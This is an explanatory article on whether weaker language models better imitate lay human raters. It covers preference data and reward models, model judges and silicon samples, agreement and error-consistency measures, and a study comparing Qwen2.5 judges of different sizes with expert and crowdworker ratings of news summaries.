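# Whether weaker models are better proxies for non-expert human judgment

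## How models came to stand in for human raters

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge the models' answers by comparing them during training and scoring them in tests. Social scientists recruit people for surveys and experiments, and legal researchers recruit them for mock juries. Since about 2022, language models have taken over some of the work in all three areas. A model is a *proxy* for a specific group of people when a researcher uses its answers in place of theirs.

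The raters a model replaces are often members of the general public, or people with no special training in the subject they judge (*lay raters*, or non-experts). A leading model has learned more chemistry, law and medicine than nearly any of them, so some people conclude that a weaker model would be a better proxy.

### From one comparison to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two companies' models in reply to the same request. One rhymes neatly, while the other is looser and jokes about the fish's three-second memory. Neither is correct or incorrect, so a developer asks a person which is better and stores the request, the preferred poem and the rejected one. Many thousands of these records make up a set of *preference data*.

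*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. A single ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The training set covered about 33,000 requests.

OpenAI then trained a *reward model*, a language model altered so that it takes in a request and an answer and puts out one number, the score r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

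P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. No person rates anything at this stage. The judgment of the goldfish poems affects this step only by slightly changing the scores of many other answers.

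So the reward model was already an imperfect proxy for its raters. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their contractors and tested them on the remaining fifth, the models predicted 69.6 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose choices they had trained on. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), also reports significant disagreement, even between labelers who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent.

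### How models took over the work

At first, developers had no alternative to human labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, as the earliest documented large-scale use of model-made data for this kind of training. A model receives a request, two answers marked A and B, and a principle from a written list. In the early version, researchers used the letter to which the model gave the higher probability as the label. The later steps did not change, and a reward model learned from these labels as it would from human ones. Labels or scores from a model are called *synthetic feedback*.

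Lambert dates the main shift from human raters to models to the arrival of GPT-4 and models of its class, because earlier ones such as GPT-3.5 were too unreliable for supervision. Much of the shift after that was due to price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 260,000 comparisons would cost at least $260,000 from people and under $2,600 from a model.

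Lambert also says that, as a rule of thumb, human labels are noisier but less biased than synthetic ones. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of labels, but a model's errors tend to point the same way, and training can pass them on.

Two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI show how far models have replaced human raters. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes having a pool of models produce four answers to each request and OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines answer pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs that need no judge, because the developers treat a large model's answer as preferred and a much smaller model's answer as rejected. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined both procedures and found that they rely on other models to determine which answer is better.

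The leading companies disclose less, and Lambert says the balance between human and synthetic labels in their latest models is unknown. Lambert adds that professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models. Companies also regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they do not think synthetic labels can fully replace it.

Models also came to stand in for human raters in scoring finished outputs. A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs, usually against a list of criteria. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) highlights two 2023 studies in its short history of the practice. Zheng and colleagues compared capable models with human voters on chatbot answers and found the models useful but systematically biased. A method called G-Eval had GPT-4 fill in a form with explicit criteria. Neither study established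 whether smaller models judge as reliably, so the practice developed around strong ones.

In the social sciences, the model replaces the person who answers the questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method. A researcher gives the model a *persona prompt*, which tells it to answer as a particular person (say, a 68-year-old retired teacher from Ohio), then presents the survey question or experimental situation and records the reply. Repeating this with many personas yields a *silicon sample*, a set of model answers that the researcher treats as a sample of people. A "digital twin" is a more detailed variant whose prompt contains one real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts. The attractions include low cost, access to groups that are hard to recruit, and the ability to use questionnaires longer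 than a person would sit through.

Mock jury researchers can use the same technique by giving the model a case summary instead of a survey and asking it for a verdict instead of an opinion. Software developers do something similar when they have a model play the customer to test a chatbot before real customers use it.

### How common model raters are now

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) counted evaluation methods in 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1 percent of the papers used a model judge. In 2025, 46 percent did, more than the 43 percent that used human raters. Only 16 percent of the 2025 papers checked a model judge against people.

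New benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, also increasingly rely on language models for scoring. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) covers 14,767 papers that introduce or update benchmarks. The share of papers using a language model for scoring rose from 25.8 percent in the first eight months of 2024 to 40.3 percent in the same months of 2026, while the share using direct human judging fell from 9.8 to 4.7 percent. Other kinds of scoring, such as comparison with a reference answer, remain more common than either, and many benchmarks combine several kinds.

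Both counts relied on models to read the papers, since neither team could read thousands by hand. Yang and colleagues tested their procedure on 110 papers and found that it matched human readers about 95 percent of the time on whether a paper used a model judge. Wang checked by hand that a sample of papers belonged in the collection, but did not measure the accuracy of the labels for scoring method. The increase is large enough that labelling errors are unlikely to explain it, though the exact percentages are less reliable.

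Nobody has a comparable count for surveys. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical account of silicon sampling, Recht (2026) mentions several sought-after startups and hundreds of research papers. The practice is prominent enough that the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, has tested it. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that surveys built on digital twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

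### Who the human raters are

The phrase "agrees with humans" doesn't specify which humans. Some raters are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks on an online platform. Others are annotators whom a company selects and instructs, like the InstructGPT contractors, who passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Others are professionals such as physicians or translators. An *expert rater* is someone with professional training or long practice in the subject they judge. A trained annotator may have long experience of rating answers and still be a lay rater when the answer is about kidney disease.

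Published studies are often vague about who their human raters were. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers in which people had evaluated long generated texts. Of these, 29 percent gave no information about the raters' backgrounds, and 65 percent gave none about where the raters came from. Among the papers that did describe their raters, half used people they called domain experts, 31 percent used students, and 13 percent used the papers' own authors. The most common number of raters was three. A model reported to match human judgment in such a study may therefore have been compared with only three graduate students.

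The particular group of raters with whom a researcher compares a model is the *panel*, and changing the panel can change the verdict on the model. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models of that period on 20 datasets and found that, where the task was to give a grade on a scale, every model's scores lay closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found the reverse on one set of news summaries, where a single judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.)

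Preference training also depends on who is on the panel. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### What makes a model weaker

A *weaker model* is one with lower general capability than another. A model can be weaker for several reasons, and the most familiar is its size. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and most models today have billions of them. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to set the parameters. It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so two models of equal size can differ greatly in training compute, and a recent small model can outperform an older large one.

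Models also differ in how they are trained. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The result is a *base model*, which only continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers people approve of, and this stage uses preference data.

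The effect of post-training can outweigh a large difference in size. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred answers from a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, the corresponding base model, with 175 billion. The post-trained model is therefore weaker if judged by parameter count but stronger if judged by its answers. The same project used a small proxy to train even the largest version of InstructGPT, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI chose that size because it saved compute and because training larger reward models could be unstable, and did not cite resemblance to the raters as a reason.

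Finally, many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much. This *reasoning effort* changes a model's capability without changing its parameters, so the same model can be weaker at a low setting than at a high one. A study that compares a "small" commercial model with a "large" one may be varying all of these things at once.

### Two opposing intuitions

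Aluminium melts at about 660 degrees Celsius, but few people know this, and a hundred passers-by asked to guess would probably give answers scattered over many hundreds of degrees. Researchers have tested models by instructing them to guess as an ordinary person would. A model that learned the right figure in training must set it aside and then produce an error of a plausible size. If it fails to set the figure aside, it answers 660, and a hundred simulated passers-by all give the correct answer. A weaker model that doesn't reliably know the figure has nothing to set aside. The same argument applies to rating, because a judge that detects a subtle flaw in an explanation will mark down an answer that a lay rater would have liked.

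The opposing intuition is that larger models should imitate people better, because imitation is itself a skill that may improve along with other skills. An experienced teacher can often predict a pupil's wrong answer better than another pupil can, because the teacher has seen the mistake many times and understands where it comes from. Pretraining exercises a similar skill. Internet text includes many mistaken writers, and a base model that continues a confused forum post in an equally confused way predicts better than one that corrects it. A weak model also may not be ignorant in the way people are. It might put the melting point of aluminium at 66 degrees, which anyone who has cooked in an aluminium pan would rule out.

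These intuitions conflict only if a capable model cannot keep its knowledge out of its answers when instructed to. Size may not determine whether it can. Post-training favours correct and helpful answers over faithful continuation of the preceding text, which could make a model of any size worse at imitating someone who lacks that knowledge.

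## The claim and the ways of testing it

The case for using a weaker model as a proxy for non-experts rests on four premises:

1. Lay people and experts judge the same material differently.
2. As models become more capable, their judgments move closer to those of experts.
3. That movement takes their judgments further from those of lay people.
4. A weaker model makes its mistakes on the same items as lay people do.

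A researcher can test whether lay people and experts differ by having both groups rate the same items. If lay ratings predict expert ratings about as well as lay raters predict one another, there is no separate lay judgment to imitate, and a judge that matches experts will match lay people too. The answer varies with the task. In SummEval, the collection of news summaries that Narayanan used, the average ratings of experts and crowdworkers were almost unrelated, but the two groups might hardly differ on whether a sentence is grammatical.

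The premise that more capable models are closer to experts would be false if agreement with experts stayed level or fell as models became more capable. An early study shows why this premise shouldn't be taken for granted. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of model-written answers to questions in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with a model judge 68 percent of the time and the psychologists 64 percent, where guessing would have given about 50 percent. These figures can't show whether agreement changes with capability, so a test of the premise has to compare the same expert choices with those of weaker and stronger judges.

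A model can also move closer to experts without moving away from lay people. Where the two groups agree, a model that corrects a mistake moves closer to both. The third premise would therefore be refuted if agreement with a lay panel held steady or rose with capability, even if agreement with experts rose too. Lay agreement is usually expected to fall because a capable model cannot set its knowledge aside, and there is some evidence for this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models exam questions whose difficulty for real students was known. Questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models, and telling a model to answer as a weak student did little to change that.

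The premise about shared mistakes is the hardest to meet, because a model can be wrong as often as lay people but about different things. It fails if a weak model and lay people miss the same items no more often than expected by chance, or no more often than a stronger model and lay people do. So far the evidence is mixed. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (*Take Out Your Calculators*, 2026) had models play classrooms of American students answering 631 mathematics questions, then correlated the share of simulated students who got each question right with the share of real students who did. Gemma 2 9B, which answers 72 percent of the questions correctly when not playing a student, gave correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, depending on the school grade. Qwen2.5 32B, which answers 93 percent correctly, gave 0.51 to 0.62.

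"Weaker" here means worse at mathematics, not smaller, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters also answered 93 percent correctly. Being weaker wasn't enough to make a model a good proxy, since Llama 3.1 8B answered 81 percent correctly but had lower correlations than both, at 0.42 to 0.44. When Li and colleagues asked models to estimate difficulty directly, very weak models were nearly useless. The average rank correlation with real difficulty was 0.04 for Llama 2 7B and 0.44 for GPT-4.1, although the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The two studies don't contradict each other, because estimating where students go wrong is a different task from going wrong in the same places.

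### What lay judgment consists of

Suppose someone taking blood-pressure tablets asks two chatbots whether ibuprofen is safe. One gives a long, confident yes. The other replies briefly that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and suggests asking a pharmacist. A lay rater may prefer the long answer for any of several reasons.

The rater may not know that ibuprofen affects blood pressure (*missing knowledge*), or may know it vaguely but treat length and confidence as signs of quality (a *mental shortcut*). *Values and tastes* also matter, because some people resent being sent to a pharmacist and would rather take the risk. A hundred lay raters would also not all choose the same answer, and this variation is the *spread*.

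A model's capability most directly affects what knowledge it lacks. A weak model that has not learned about ibuprofen might choose the long answer, as the rater did, but fail to reproduce the rater's irritation at being referred elsewhere. A strong model might spot the medical error and still predict people's tastes well because it has learned from large amounts of preference data. Either model might give the same answer a hundred times in a row and so show none of the spread in human answers.

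The argument from shared mistakes applies only to judgments that can be wrong. Preferring one goldfish poem to another is not an error, and a model's ignorance of chemistry doesn't make its preferences among poems more ordinary. Researchers can test a model on such preferences only by comparing its choices with people's. To test whether a model takes the same mental shortcuts as people, they need an experiment designed to reveal those shortcuts. For instance, people who try to write down a random series of coin flips switch between heads and tails too often. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that tested GPT models for this and other known human biases.

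### Agreement and shared errors

The simplest measure is *item agreement*, the share of items on which the model and the panel give the same answer:

agreement = (number of items with the same answer) / (number of items)

Measuring agreement suits preference labels, since each label either matches the choice a person would have made or doesn't. The human baseline is below 100 percent because people contradict one another and even themselves. In one digital-twin study that Hullman and colleagues discuss, simulated people reproduced survey answers 85 percent as accurately as real people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

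Two judges who hardly look at the items can still agree often. If a panel calls 90 of 100 answers acceptable, a model that calls every answer acceptable agrees with it on 90. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each judge gives each answer. Here it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means the judges agree less often than they would by chance.

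For items with a correct answer, a researcher can ignore what each judge answered and record only whether it was right. *Error overlap* then measures whether two judges are wrong on the same items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed the version now in common use to compare people with image-recognition networks. They count the items on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and compare that share with the share expected if the errors were independent. For judges with accuracies p and q, the expected share is

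expected overlap = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

*Error consistency* is kappa calculated from the observed and expected error overlap. On yes/no items, two judges who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so error overlap equals item agreement. On items with four options, they may have chosen different wrong answers, but the item still counts toward error overlap.

The correction matters a great deal when judges are accurate. As Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, point out, two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time will overlap on 90.5 percent of items with no connection between their errors. They also rewrite error consistency in a form that is easier to interpret:

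κ = 2 × Cov(m, h) / (1 − expected overlap)

Here m is 1 when the model gets an item right and 0 when it doesn't, h is the share of people who get that item right, and Cov is their covariance. The value is high when the model fails on the items that most people fail on.

Research on vision suggests that weak systems do not necessarily fail as people do. The 16 networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested recognised fewer of the distorted images than people did. On two of the three kinds of distorted image, the networks' error consistency with people was close to zero, while their consistency with one another was higher than that between people.

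Athreya and Malladi compared the answers of 45 newer vision models on 80 silhouettes with those of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, and only four of those 34 were as consistent with the human errors as people were with each other. But across all 45 models, accuracy and error consistency had a positive rank correlation of 0.38, so less accurate models did not generally make more human-like errors. The claim that weaker models are better proxies fits one group of seven openly available models better, since the model with the most human-like errors in that group was less accurate than people.

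### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no questions, a lay panel's majority answer is correct on 60, a weak model is also correct on 60, and a strong model is correct on 95.

If the weak model's errors are independent of the lay panel's, both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of items and both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, so they agree on 52 percent. For the strong model, the figures are 0.95 × 0.6 = 57 percent and 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 percent, for a total of 59 percent. The strong model therefore agrees with the panel more often, even though its accuracy is 95 percent and the panel's is 60 percent.

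Improving the weak model until it matches the strong one means correcting 35 wrong answers. The panel is right on 60 percent of all items, so about 21 of those corrections bring the model into agreement with the panel and about 14 take it out of agreement, for a net gain of seven. More generally, when errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy by one percentage point changes its agreement with a panel of accuracy q by 2q − 1 points, which is positive whenever the panel is right more than half the time. On yes/no questions of that kind, then, a more capable model agrees less with lay people than a weaker one does only if the weaker one shares their errors.

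To agree with the panel on more items than the strong model does, the weak model must share at least 20 of its 40 errors with the panel, compared with 16 by chance. If both are wrong on s items, each is wrong alone on 40 − s, and they agree on the remaining 20 + 2s. This exceeds the strong model's 59 only when s is greater than 19.5.

| Model | Errors shared with the panel | Items agreed on | Error consistency (κ) | Gap in accuracy |
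|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, independent errors | 16 of 40 | 52 | 0 | 0 points |
| Weak, some shared errors | 20 of 40 | 60 | 0.17 | 0 points |
| Weak, all errors shared | 40 of 40 | 100 | 1 | 0 points |
| Strong, independent errors | 2 of 5 | 59 | 0 | 35 points |
| Strong, all errors shared | 5 of 5 | 65 | 0.15 | 35 points |

A study's choice of measure can determine which model it recommends. When the same two models' errors are independent, the strong model scores higher on item agreement, the two tie on error consistency, and the weak model comes closer to the panel on accuracy because its rate matches the panel's exactly. A researcher who reported only that rate could call the weak model a perfect proxy.

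The bottom row of the table also shows that error consistency does not make models of very different accuracy fully comparable, even though it adjusts for expected overlap. The panel makes every mistake that the strong model makes there, yet kappa is only 0.15 because the strong model makes five errors and the panel makes forty.

A weak model could in principle agree with the panel on all 100 items, whereas a model that was right on every item would agree on exactly 60. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual weak models come close to full agreement.

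### Correlation with a panel's average

When raters give grades instead of yes/no answers, researchers usually average the panel's grades for each item and correlate the result with the model's grades. With mᵢ for the model's grade on item i, hᵢ for the panel's average grade, and M and H for the averages of each over all items, the correlation is

r = Σ(mᵢ − M)(hᵢ − H) / √[Σ(mᵢ − M)² × Σ(hᵢ − H)²]

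To interpret r, Narayanan computed a human baseline by correlating each rater with the average of the rest of the panel. Narayanan also computed a ceiling. Grades from a small panel contain random error, and even a perfect judge cannot predict that part. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater (the correlation between single ratings drawn from two members of the panel), the reliability of an average over k raters is

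Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

and the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach is √Rₖ. For the crowdworkers' grades for coherence in SummEval, R₁ was 0.49. That gives a ceiling of about 0.70 against one rater and 0.91 against the average of five. The same judge can therefore look much better simply because the researcher hired more raters. A high ceiling shows only that the raters are consistent with one another, and a panel can be consistent about something other than what the researcher meant to measure.

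Averaging also removes the spread between people, and correlation does not measure how the model uses the scale. If every grade moves twice as far from the average, r stays the same. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of model answers to executive decision tasks, DeepSeek v4-Pro acted as judge and correlated better with the human evaluators than they did with each other. But it overrated the best answers and underrated the worst. *EuroExec* attributes the strong correlation partly to that exaggeration and finds that the judge's scores lacked the subtlety of the human scores. The correlation therefore does not by itself show that the judge represented the average person better than any one evaluator could.

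### Distributions and experimental effects

A survey researcher often cares less about who gave which answer than about how many people gave each one. *Total variation distance* compares the two sets of proportions. If P(k) is the share of people who give answer k, and Q(k) is the share in the silicon sample,

distance = ½ × Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. If people split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three answers and the simulated people split 80, 15 and 5, the distance is 0.3, meaning that 30 percent of the simulated answers would have to change to match the people's.

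This measure can conflict with accuracy about individuals. Suppose 60 percent of a group would answer yes. A model that predicts yes for everybody is right about 60 percent of them, but its distance from the real distribution is 0.4. A model that assigns yes to a random 60 percent is right about only 52 percent of them, but its distance is 0. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this conflict in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*. Adding personal details to the prompts generally improved predictions of individual answers but sometimes moved the simulated population further from the real one.

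For counts and other numbers, the size of an error matters as well. *Wasserstein distance* is the average amount the simulated answers would have to shift for their distribution to match the human one. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to test ten models on an unpublished 2010 experiment about buying instant noodles, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Participants said how many packets they would buy under each of 12 promotions. As a baseline, the researchers pooled all the human answers and used that one distribution for every promotion. Its average distance from the real answers was 0.64 packets, compared with 1.47 for the best model.

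Averages hid such failures. Four of the ten models had every simulated shopper buy noodles under every promotion. They still came within five percentage points of the human purchase rate, because nearly everyone in the original experiment had chosen to buy. The models were better at predicting which brand people would choose, and several beat every baseline on that task.

Experiments compare groups, so researchers also check whether a model reproduces an *effect*, such as people giving more to a charity after reading about one child than after reading statistics. The loosest check is whether the effect has the same direction and reaches statistical significance. A stricter one compares its size, often as a standardised difference:

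d = (average in group A − average in group B) / standard deviation within the groups

Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. A model that produces significant results in nearly every test will reproduce most real effects, so the success rate means little without the false-positive rate.

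Effect sizes have a further problem when simulated people differ too little from one another, a common fault known as variance compression. Halving the standard deviation doubles d, even if the model gets the difference between the groups exactly right. High item agreement offers no protection against errors at this level either. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90 percent accurate biased an estimated relationship by about 30 percent, because a small number of errors can distort a comparison when they fall mostly in one group. (Statistical methods exist for correcting model labels with a smaller set of human ones.)

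### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) supply one by comparing the model with individual panel members. They recommend at least three raters and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The procedure leaves out one rater at a time. For every item, the researcher computes how well the model's answer matches those of the remaining raters, and how well the excluded rater's answer does. For categories, the match is the share of remaining raters who gave the same answer. For numerical grades, it is the typical distance from theirs, with smaller distances counting as better. Two percentages follow:

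ρ(model) = share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the excluded rater does

ρ(rater) = share of items on which the excluded rater matches the others at least as well as the model does

Ties count for both. The model beats that rater if a statistical test shows that

ρ(model) > ρ(rater) − ε

The allowance ε accounts for a model being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for the number of comparisons. To rank several models, Calderon and colleagues average ρ(model) over all the raters.

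They also prove that the judge with a perfect average is one that always gives the panel's majority answer for categories and the panel's mean for numerical grades. That is a sensible ideal for someone who wants reliable labels, but no lay person behaves that way. In the worked example, the panel has three lay raters, each right on 60 percent of items, with errors independent of one another's and of the models'. The strong model, which makes one eighth as many errors as the weak one, gets an expected average of about 93 percent. The weak model gets 87.5 percent, even though it is statistically identical to a member of the panel.

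The paper recommends expert raters wherever possible because it uses the panel's judgments to approximate the correct answer. A researcher looking for a proxy for lay judgment has to recruit lay raters instead, because passing the test against experts doesn't show that a model judges as lay people do.

When a project can afford only one expert, a variant uses that expert's answers as the reference, and the researcher checks whether the model or a non-expert matches them more closely. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. This helps someone deciding whether to finish an expert's labelling with a model or with lay workers. It is also relevant to the premise that capable models move towards experts, because it shows whether a model is closer to that expert than most of the lay raters are. A weak model that was a good lay proxy should match the expert no more closely than the lay raters do.

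Lopsided grades can distort the results. On the expert ratings in SummEval, the small model Mistral 7B had the highest average ρ, at 0.62, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. Yet the correlation with the experts' grades was only 0.12 for Mistral and 0.54 for GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues traced this discrepancy to one criterion, whether the summary is consistent with the article. The experts gave the top grade for consistency 89 percent of the time. Mistral's grades were similarly lopsided, while the other models gave the top grade only about 30 percent of the time.

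*SLMJury* (2026), which compares 16 small model judges, contains a similar reversal on the same expert ratings. These are its figures for three Qwen2.5 models that differ mainly in size:

| Parameters | Exact matches | Mean squared error | Correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 69.0% | 1.17 | 0.176 | 0.065 |
| 3 billion | 43.6% | 3.89 | 0.333 | 0.088 |
| 7 billion | 63.8% | 1.80 | 0.355 | 0.181 |

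Of the three models, the smallest has the most exact matches and the lowest squared error, but also the lowest correlation and kappa. A paper that reported only exact matches and squared error could present this as evidence that small models grade more like people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare grades, so that a judge gains little by repeating the most common grade. They also found that a simpler remedy, putting four graded examples in the prompt, shifted the larger models' grades towards the human pattern. Two of those models then passed the test on SummEval. At least part of Mistral's advantage therefore came from how it used the grading scale, which the larger models could learn from a few examples.

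## Whether larger model judges follow experts or lay raters

Narayanan's study of the SummEval summaries uses lay and expert ratings of the same items, and model judges that differ in little besides size. In SummEval, 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The two groups' ratings are separate in the published data.

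Narayanan had six versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, rate the same summaries. All six are post-trained and range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, so "weaker" here means smaller. Each score was the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gave each digit, so a judge that gave 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each produced a score of 3.5. The table shows each judge's correlation with each panel's average rating, averaged over the four qualities.

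| Judge | Correlation with the experts | Correlation with the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| 3 billion | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| 14 billion | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| 32 billion | 0.550 | 0.039 |
| One human rater, against the rest of the same panel | 0.761 | 0.622 |

Agreement with the experts roughly quadrupled from the smallest judge to the largest. About two thirds of the gain came between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the 3-billion judge agreed with them less than the 1.5-billion one did. Narayanan attributes that dip to sensitivity to the prompt's wording, but could not check this because he used only one prompt template.

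Agreement with the crowdworkers was near zero at every model size, and the highest value among the 24 combinations of judge and quality was 0.073. The small judges therefore resembled the crowd no more than the large ones did. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with the 0.5-billion one to approximate ordinary readers would have lost most of the agreement with experts without improving agreement with the crowdworkers.

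### What the crowdworkers were rating

The crowdworkers' ratings were too consistent for careless clicking to explain correlations near zero. Each worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, while random answers would have given about zero. On relevance, the crowdworkers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did. SummEval also screened the workers, accepted only native English speakers and paid them an average of $12 an hour.

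Weakness alone does not explain why the judges failed to predict the crowd's ratings, because the experts did about as badly. Depending on the quality being rated, the experts' average ratings correlated with the crowd's at between 0.006 and 0.072, and the 32-billion-parameter judge's at between 0.025 and 0.073. Even a model that reproduced the experts' ratings perfectly would have been almost useless for predicting the crowd's.

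To find out what each panel responded to, Narayanan grouped the summaries by which of 16 summarisation systems wrote them and calculated how much of the variation in ratings lay between the groups. This share, η², is 0 when every group has the same average and 1 when ratings differ only between groups. It was 0.18 to 0.34 for the experts and 0.32 to 0.45 for the largest judge. For the crowd it was about 0.01, no more than randomly shuffled ratings would give, so the crowd's ratings could not separate good summarisation systems from bad ones.

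When grouped by news article instead, the crowd's ratings had an η² between 0.11 and 0.16, compared with about 0.06 for shuffled ratings. Something about an article, perhaps its subject, raised or lowered the crowd's ratings of all 16 of its summaries.

Most of the crowdworkers' agreement remains unexplained, however. The average of five workers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.83, so roughly five sixths of the variation in those averages reflects something the workers had in common. Articles and systems together account for at most a sixth. The rest of the agreement was about individual summaries, and neither the experts nor any of the judges shared it. Length doesn't explain it, since the crowd's ratings hardly correlated with length. Crowdworkers did tend to give a summary similar grades on all four qualities, as people do when they judge by an overall impression, but their overall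 impressions correlated at only 0.068 with the experts'.

Both SummEval panels received the same instructions, but the experts rated every summary twice and could see one another's first scores in the second round. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing other people's scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance predicts, was 0.49 for the crowdworkers. For the experts it rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, so they agreed less than the crowdworkers did until they saw each other's scores. Some of the difference between experts and lay raters in SummEval may therefore come from the experts having seen those scores.

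The study covers one dataset, one model family and one prompt template, and the judges' criteria were not the exact instructions that the human raters saw. It also could not test whether agreeing more with experts makes a model agree less with lay people, because the crowd's ratings had nothing in common with the experts' and agreement with the crowd could hardly fall from 0.03. A fairer test would use a task on which lay and expert ratings partly coincide, so that a model's agreement with lay raters has room to fall. Such data are scarce. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan checked that researchers use to validate judges, only SummEval allowed the full item-by-item comparison.

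### Agreement with professionals

The same split appeared earlier in machine translation. Narayanan describes a 2021 study in which Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate machine translations using a detailed scheme for marking errors, then compared the results with crowdsourced scores. The two groups ranked the translation systems substantially differently. Some automatic metrics, which compare numerical representations of texts, agreed with the professionals more than the crowd did. These metrics are much simpler than today's language models, so even a fairly weak judge can be closer to experts than lay people are. As in SummEval, though, the professionals and the crowd differed in rating method as well as training.

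Several other studies compare models with professionals but have no lay panel. They can show whether more capable judges agree more with experts, but not how their agreement with lay raters changes. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had models grade long answers to law exam questions from the University of Zurich, using the professors' answers as a reference. Three people with Swiss master's degrees in law independently graded 50 of the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers applied the alternative annotator test with no allowance for the model's lower cost.

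Among single models, only proprietary ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 consistently passed. That fits the premise that stronger judges are closer to experts. But Fan and colleagues found that two open models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, passed as a pair when the lower of their two grades counted. Taking the lower grade makes a judge stricter, so the open models may have failed alone partly because they graded too leniently rather than because they understood the law poorly. The researchers had also refined the grading prompt with GPT-4o as the judge, which may have given that model an advantage.

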